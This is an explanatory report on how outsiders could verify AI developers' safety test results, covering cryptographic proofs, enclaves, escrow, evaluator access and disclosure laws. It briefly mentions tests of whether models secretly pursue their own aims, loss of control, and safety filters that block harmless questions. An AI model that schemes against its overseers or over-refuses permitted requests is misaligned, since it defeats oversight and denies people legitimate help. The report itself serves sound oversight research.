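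Sable could cover the original settings, since it also proves the sampling and the stopping point. At Solberg's price of 6.4 cents per proof, proving the 500 replies would cost about $32 and take 13 hours on one GPU. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them, the number produced by 40 runs of the 500-request test, would reveal a closed model's weights. For now, Sable suits open models, but a reader with the hardware could repeat the run on those instead.

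FlashProve and Sable also prove a version of the model that computes in whole numbers, because ordinary rounding makes a model's output vary. This raises the same doubt as the 4-bit copy in the enclave. Anthropic compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number model's preferred tokens, and Ticong reports that none matched in full. A low rate of disagreement per token could explain this. On one set of texts the two versions disagreed on 6.8% of tokens, and if such disagreements were independent, a 100-token reply would match in full less than once in a thousand times. The loss in benchmark scores looks modest. Solberg found that two Qwen3 models lost no more than 1.7 points on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic, though neither is a test of refusals. To be sure that customers get the model in the proof, the developer would have to serve them the whole-number version.

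Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, tries to avoid this by proving replies from unmodified servers. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, and Song has not yet finished the argument that this form of the proof hides the weights.

Partial checks require less computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only a sample of a model's layers and reports a single run on a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the provider commits to all the intermediate values of a computation and reveals a few, which the customer can check in 12 milliseconds. However, the provider must also reveal the weights used to compute those values, and a false value among the rest may go undetected.

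### Tang's three steps

In 2026, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposed that developers give every deployed snapshot a public identity hash, record the system-card run in a trusted execution environment (TEE), and place the model in escrow for later release.

A developer could include a **public identity hash** in the model's name, so that if "Model 4.5" changed, its hash would change too. This would help against the silent updates that the HAL team ran into, and it would take almost no work. But a developer that wanted to hide a change could keep using the old hash. Tang therefore wants deterministic inference, so that someone with the weights can reproduce a recorded reply exactly. That would slow the developer's servers considerably, and outsiders couldn't do the check because they don't have the weights.

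Hardware attestation could supplement the hash in the meantime. In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) tested this on an emulated security chip. The checking program detected a change in the model's digest and rejected an old attestation presented as new. Sokolov cautions that an emulator proves nothing about real hardware, and that many deployments don't record the model in the attested state.

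The hash should also cover more than the weights. A hash of the weights alone could have missed every change that OpenAI made to GPT-5.5's safeguards. Tang's comparison with software, where a published list gives a hash for each component, suggests that the developer should hash the standing instructions and filters too.

Tang wants a recorded run, with complete transcripts, hashes of the inputs and an attestation. The Gemini pilot shows this is possible for a simple set of prompts and a model that fits on one GPU. A system card covers much more, including months of work by human testers and agents that need outside tools, and most of that would not fit into an enclave. Complete transcripts would also reveal an evaluator's secret requests, which is why *Attestable Audits* releases only the total. The enclave could instead encrypt the transcripts and leave the key with a third party.

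**Escrow.** The developer would deposit the exact model it deployed and commit in advance to a rule for its release, for example once public models exceed it on every tracked risk. After the release, anyone could hash the weights, compare the result with the hash published years earlier and replay the recorded test. Storage would cost little, since a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes. Security is harder, because the deposit is another copy that thieves could target. The developer could encrypt it and split the key among five holders, so that any three could open it together.

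The weak point of escrow is the rule for when to release the model. Somebody has to judge whether public models have caught up on every risk, and the developer has a commercial reason to say they haven't. A fixed date would be clearer, but the model might still be dangerous when it is released. The holder also has to keep the software that runs the model, because the weights may be unusable without it ten years later. Even if escrow works as planned, the check comes long after customers relied on the score, so it mainly deters developers that expect to care about their reputation by then. Tang suggests zero-knowledge proofs for the years before release.

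### Comparing the methods

Bucknall and colleagues also consider a simpler arrangement, in which both sides show their secrets to a neutral person or organisation that runs the test and reports the result.

| Method | Cost | Whom or what readers must trust | Largest model so far | How the developer could still mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE | Under 7% more computing on a GPU, plus contracts and code review | The chip manufacturers, the attestation service and the enclave's software | One that fits on a single GPU | Load a different model from the one it sells |
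| Zero-knowledge proof | 72 to 94 times the usual GPU time (FlashProve) | The cryptography and the checking software | 400 billion parameters, in whole-number form | Prove one version and serve another |
| Escrow | Storage and security for years | The holder, and whoever decides on release | No technical limit | Delay the release until nobody cares |
| Trusted human evaluator | Skilled staff and long negotiations | The evaluator's competence and independence | No technical limit | Show the evaluator a different snapshot |

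For a test with secret requests, the practical options are a TEE and a human evaluator, because the developer has to see the requests to make a zero-knowledge proof. Zero-knowledge proofs are better suited to public tests of secret models. Of the four methods, only a human evaluator can notice something nobody thought to specify, such as a filter that blocks harmless questions along with harmful ones. But neutral evaluators whom both sides accept are hard to find, and a developer has to give up some control to let one in.

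Some of these methods are worth combining. For example, the evaluator could run the 500 requests in a TEE, and the developer could serve customers from enclaves that check the audited hash. That would rule out the substitution in the table's first row, at least for customers who verify the attestation.

### Tests that the developer ran elsewhere

The developer can still test its five sets of standing instructions on its own machines, using its own harmful requests, and then run only the fifth set in the enclave. The attestation will be genuine, but it will not record the other four sets.

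Keeping the requests secret limits this a little. The developer can test its drafts on similar requests but not on the evaluator's, so it can't pick a draft that happened to do well on those 500. The evaluator also has to upload its test for every session, so it can count the sessions. If the developer owns the test, it can run twenty sessions alone and publish one. In *Attestable Audits*, the enclave publishes a first statement before any model is loaded, so a session without a result might leave a record, but that statement doesn't identify the model. In the system that Trask and colleagues built, whoever rents the enclave can also switch it off. Their paper opens with the 27 private variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena, but a developer could still put 27 variants through separate double-blind evaluations and announce only the best.

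Zero-knowledge proofs may even make selection cheaper, because the developer can compute the replies first and prove them later. It can test twenty drafts without generating any proofs, then generate them only for the draft that scores best.

Escrow holds the model that the developer released, but not the developer's discarded drafts or unpublished scores. After the release, outsiders could run the missing tests themselves. If the developer had published nine good results and withheld three bad ones, outsiders might find the same three weaknesses, but they would not know whether the developer had known about them. A human evaluator can ask the staff what other tests they ran and request the computing logs, if the contract allows it.

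## Outside evaluators, auditors and legal duties to publish

A developer can provide signatures and proofs without telling an evaluator what other tests it ran. Someone outside the company needs the power to see the full list of tests, compare it with other records, and object publicly when a result is missing. If the developer in the example ran its 500 requests with all five sets of standing instructions, an auditor who could read the company's usage logs would find about 2,500 test requests and ask about the other 2,000. The developer could delete those logs, but it would have to involve more employees in the deception, and any of them might reveal it.

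### Who pays, who gets access and who approves the report

| Evaluator | Access | Funding | Control over publication | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited evaluator | An unreleased snapshot, often for days | Fees or free use of models from the developer, or donations | The developer often has to approve the report | Needs the next invitation |
| Embedded evaluator | Much like an employee's | A commercial partnership with the developer | Depends on the contract | May sell other services with the developer |
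| Independent auditor, as proposed | Internal records, staff and the model itself | Ideally a shared fund | Standard terms that the developer cannot negotiate away | Wants repeat business if the developer chooses it |
| Government institute | By agreement, or by law in the EU | Taxes | The government | The government may want its own industry to succeed |

Invited evaluators are in a weak position. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test Astra before its release but got only four, and reduced the scope of its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining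 power. An evaluator that refuses poor terms loses its access, while the developer can still release the model. However, SecureBio disclosed the shortfall, so readers can give less weight to a reassuring result.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) finds that outside evaluators often receive limited access, little information and little time. *Evaluation Awareness*, published by the policy think tank IAPS, adds that Apollo Research, METR and the US government's testing centre all lack the time and access for rigorous tests.

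Control over publication matters even more for missing results. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of the company's contracts with outside testers. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. OpenAI offers to pay every tester, whatever they find, though some decline. One excerpt makes the outputs of any unreleased snapshot confidential. If a tester finds that an early snapshot explains how to make a weapon, and OpenAI then releases a different snapshot, the tester still needs written permission to publish the finding. Under another excerpt, researchers can publish non-commercial results from the released version without permission, but those results don't cover the discarded snapshot.

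Few developers have published their terms with outside testers. OpenAI has approved some unflattering reports, including METR's on GPT-5.6 Sol, but readers cannot tell how many reports never appeared. A tester could reduce this problem by negotiating in advance a narrow right to announce that it tested a model and that the developer blocked publication.

Evaluators embedded in an AI company can see more than those outside it. In mid-September 2026 Anthropic announced that staff of Accenture, a consulting firm, would work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, so they could learn of tests that no report mentions. However, Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to companies, and according to NPR neither firm's press release addressed the potential conflict of interest. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*,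 questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. How much readers outside the company benefit depends largely on whether Accenture may publish findings that Anthropic dislikes.

Refusing payment only partly protects an evaluator's independence. METR takes no fees from AI companies, but it has disclosed that getting free computing and access to unreleased models from them gives it a reason to stay on good terms.

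Government institutes don't need the developers' money, but they can be just as secretive. The US centre has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that the centre's evaluations may be rigorous but are not independent of industry influence. In August, the Cato Institute (2026) criticised a federal evaluation framework that would keep its criteria, evaluators and reasoning hidden from the public. A campaign group then requested the records and received 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that almost nobody knows what the framework contains.

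### Four questions for each rule

Laws could give outsiders power they don't have under their contracts. The questions for each rule are whether developers must publish results, whether they must include unfavourable ones, whether they must provide enough evidence for others to re-run the evaluation, and what happens if they make a false or incomplete statement.

| Rule | Publish results? | Include unfavourable ones? | Allow a re-run? | False or incomplete statements |
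|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Mostly to regulators; a public summary where necessary | In the regulators' file | Regulators can test the model themselves | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Yes, in summary, for catastrophic risks | Yes, if the test belongs to the developer's own framework | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
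| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California | Apparently not | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord | No | No | No | No penalty in the accord |

**The European Union** gives regulators the most power. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a working paper written before the Code of Practice was final, summarises the AI Act. Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must evaluate them. The European Commission's AI Office can demand information, run its own evaluations or appoint experts to do so, and have a model withdrawn from the market. Its power to fine these developers began in August 2026.

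Developers may sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The Office can ask for more, and it should, because five random replies would include at least one of the 60 wrongly graded ones in the example only 47% of the time (1 − 0.88⁵).

Accounts of the EU's rules on outside evaluators differ. NPR calls outside evaluation a recommendation, while MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) cites an evaluator who says the Code already requires signatories to give qualified outsiders adequate access, information and time. Both are roughly right, because the Code binds only companies that sign it, and Meta declined to sign. Charnock and colleagues add that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means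 in practice.

**California** relies more on public disclosure. Since January 2026, developers with annual revenue above $500 million have had to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe the kind of information removed and keep the full version for five years.

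The developer largely decides which tests count. If its framework lists nine safety evaluations and it runs three more, SB 53 gives it little reason to report the extra three. The 82% refusal rate might not count at all, because the law covers risks such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A prosecutor could argue that publishing an average of 92 is misleading when the developer knew the full average was 84, but no court seems to have tested this argument. The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million.

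The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further, requiring developers to keep test records detailed enough for third parties to replicate the procedure. The state seems to have dropped this rule when it amended the law to follow California's more closely. The rule would have been the closest US law came to requiring a manifest, even though it did not require publication.

According to MINT Research, **Illinois** SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, will require developers with revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits every year from 2028 and publish high-level summaries. An auditor may notice when a test required by the law or the company's policy is missing. But a high-level summary could report that a company followed its policy without giving any scores, and nobody could repeat a test from it. On the fourth question, audits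 help mainly by detecting false statements, since a penalty for such statements deters few people if outsiders cannot discover them. Kokotajlo wants laws to require third-party evaluations and specify how extensive they must be, which is a different duty from a compliance audit.

**The White House accord** of 29 September 2026 is less demanding. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. In the wording quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the committee receives the outside auditor's reports, but no layer includes a duty to publish them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common auditor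 or single testing method. The accord is not legally enforceable, though Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the signatories left open the possibility of turning it into law. A board committee may still act on an outside auditor's bad findings, so the accord could improve safety even if those findings are never published.

None of these rules requires a developer to publish a complete numbered list of its tests, so readers still depend on a regulator, an auditor or the developer's goodwill to find out whether a result is missing.

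### Audits, public evidence and crash tests

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes private auditors with deep, secure access to confidential information. They would check a developer's claims and judge its practices across the whole company, including those for models it uses only internally. The case for such audits is that much of the relevant detail is legitimately secret and takes an expert to interpret, so publication alone cannot give outsiders enough reason for trust. Companies already show sensitive files to financial auditors on similar terms.

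The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. The second, a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more confidential information and relies less on the company's statements. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out material deception by the company only at the fourth. Brundage and colleagues therefore do not claim that the audits they currently recommend could prove that a determined developer had withheld nothing.

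They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, work on standard terms so that companies can't seek out a lenient auditor, and observe cooling-off periods when they move to or from the industry. A separate body would oversee the auditors, as one does for auditors of company accounts in the US. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that could do such audits, including AVERI, which Brundage heads. AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers but accepts free use of their models. Brundage has suggested that developers could pay for audits as long as they do not choose the auditor.

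Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk about verification. Cotra, who co-wrote METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, is mainly concerned with the risk that people lose control of AI systems. There is no settled way to measure that risk, and companies' claims about it are too vague to confirm or refute. An auditor could therefore check a claim carefully without learning whether the model is safe. Cotra wants investigators to gather more evidence and publish as much of it as possible, for three reasons. Developers mostly learn about each other's safety work through public documents. Scientists outside the companies, who gain less from rapid progress, could help set standards. And readers could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to benefit from hiring a lenient one.

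The two proposals disagree less than they seem to. An auditor with full access could publish the evidence behind its conclusions, as METR tried to do. But Cotra accepts that trade secrets and limited staff rule out complete openness, and that readers would still have to trust investigators not to lie. METR published its methods for the Hugging Face report but withheld its prompts and code. The agreed scope also excluded how the agents' behaviour arose in training, according to MINT Research, so even careful readers could not examine its cause.

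Cotra's worry remains even if developers promise to give evaluators access. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to ensure that such access produces useful results. After the double-blind test of Gemini, for instance, AVERI sent Google a confidential report, but nobody published a score. This was not a failure, since the pilot was meant to test the method, but customers learned nothing about Gemini's safety. An access agreement would be more useful to them if it stated what the evaluator would publish and when.

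Another proposal is for developers to agree on shared methods for ordinary benchmarks, run current and older models the same way, and sign a joint report. Their methods now differ even on the same test. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, OpenAI long reported scores on 477, while Anthropic used 489 for one model and all 500 for the next. A model that solved 80% of the 477 and would have failed the other 23 would score 76% on the full set. Joint signatures would give each company a reason to object if a rival quietly changed the setup.

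Outside evaluation of AI models can be compared with Euro NCAP, which has published independent crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Carmakers take part voluntarily because good ratings sell cars. They first complained that no car could achieve the top rating, but a Volvo did within months. Euro NCAP can buy a car from a dealer and crash it without the maker's permission, but evaluators can't buy an unreleased AI model. Developers can also change a model much faster than carmakers can change a car's structure. The comparison therefore works best for released models and public tests. A joint report signed only by developers would lack Euro NCAP's independence.

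An article in Fortune (2026) supports the proposed FRONTIER Act, a US bill under which outside experts would judge whether AI companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. The article argues that the bill would also create a market for independent verification, which would draw skilled people to work outside the AI companies.

### The case against

Giving outsiders access to a model creates more ways for an attacker to reach it. A thief who steals an evaluator's password might get a version without safeguards, which evaluators often need. The British security think tank RUSI (2026) consulted 39 experts and matched kinds of access to their risks. Developers should probably give each evaluator only the access the task requires, since someone counting refusals, for example, does not need the model's weights.

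Developers also have real trade secrets. Paskov and colleagues want regulators to receive documentation that includes training data, computing power and model size, which would interest competitors. To protect this information, they suggest secure rooms on the developer's premises and legal penalties for leaks. A duty to publish a score, the number of runs and the scoring rule would reveal much less.

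The burden is heavier for small companies. If a start-up with ten engineers needs two of them for compliance, it loses a fifth of its engineering time, while a large developer would hardly notice losing two. California and Illinois largely avoid this with their $500 million thresholds, though a small company below them could still release a dangerous model. Secrecy can also hurt small developers. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the hidden federal rules.

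Evaluation science may also be too immature for legal duties. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a July 2025 report by the UK's AISI on tests of whether models secretly pursue their own aims. AISI found that many of these tests relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and led to exaggerated conclusions. If a law named today's tests, companies might keep running poor ones to comply. Paskov and colleagues warn that standards could create a false sense of security and slow work on better methods. These risks are a good reason to keep required tests easy to change, but a weaker argument against publication, because AISI could criticise the tests only after researchers had published them.

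### Would a duty to publish mean fewer tests?

A developer that must publish every result can avoid publishing bad ones by not testing for them. Polinsky and Shavell (2012) studied this problem for ordinary products in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. In their model, mandatory disclosure makes better use of the information companies already have, but companies may investigate risks more when disclosure is voluntary, because they can stay silent about what they find.

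Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has a serious fault. A thorough test always finds the fault, and a weak test finds it one time in three. The developer loses 1 unit by running either test and 10 by publishing a bad result. It gains 4 by publishing a good result and 5 by learning of the fault in time to fix it.

| Rule | Value of a thorough test | Value of a weak test | Value of no test |
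|---|---|---|---|
| The developer may withhold results | 3.3 | 3.1 | 0 |
| The developer must publish whatever it finds | 0.3 | 2.1 | 0 |

The thorough test under the second rule, for instance, is worth 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × (5 − 10) − 1 = 0.3. When the developer can withhold results, it prefers the thorough test. The duty to publish makes the weak test more attractive, so the developer finds fewer faults and fixes fewer. If the loss from a bad result were 40 instead of 10, perhaps because of a lawsuit, even the weak test would be worth −0.9, and the developer would run no tests. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that readers ignore a missing result. If readers punished a developer for having no result, it would have more reason to test.

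Little direct evidence exists on whether duties to publish make AI companies test less. Some people decline genetic tests because they fear that insurers will see the results, so fear of disclosure can deter testing, although patients differ from companies in many ways. Researchers could make a partial comparison by counting the tests in developers' reports before and after California's law took effect in January 2026. But the incidents of summer 2026 also changed how companies test, and the count would miss unpublished tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card still included unwelcome results after the law took effect, but this is weak evidence against a sharp drop in testing, because OpenAI had published such results before and may have stopped other tests that nobody knows about.

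If a law requires a minimum set of tests that includes the thorough one, the developer can't legally choose the weak test or none. In the example, it would gain 1.8 units by cheating (2.1 − 0.3), so the penalty for a skimped test, multiplied by the chance of detection, must exceed 1.8. The rule must therefore specify the number of attempts, the tools and the hours of expert effort, and someone must check them. Drug regulation similarly bars a company from selling a new drug without running the trials.

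A duty to publish can still discourage developers from running tests outside the minimum set, which are often the ones that reveal new dangers. Lawmakers could require developers to publish every result from the minimum set, but let them show exploratory results only to an auditor if they publish how many such tests they ran. Developers would then have less to lose by looking for unexpected faults, and readers would still know that other results existed. The auditor would need the right to publish details of any serious danger that the developer had not fixed.

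Developers will also train their models to pass a fixed set of tests, and may come to treat the minimum as enough. Paskov and colleagues propose a group of independent experts within the EU's institutions that would update evaluation standards regularly, perhaps every twelve months. A new model can make a test obsolete within weeks, so the group would probably need to make updates more often and keep some test questions secret until each model's final run.
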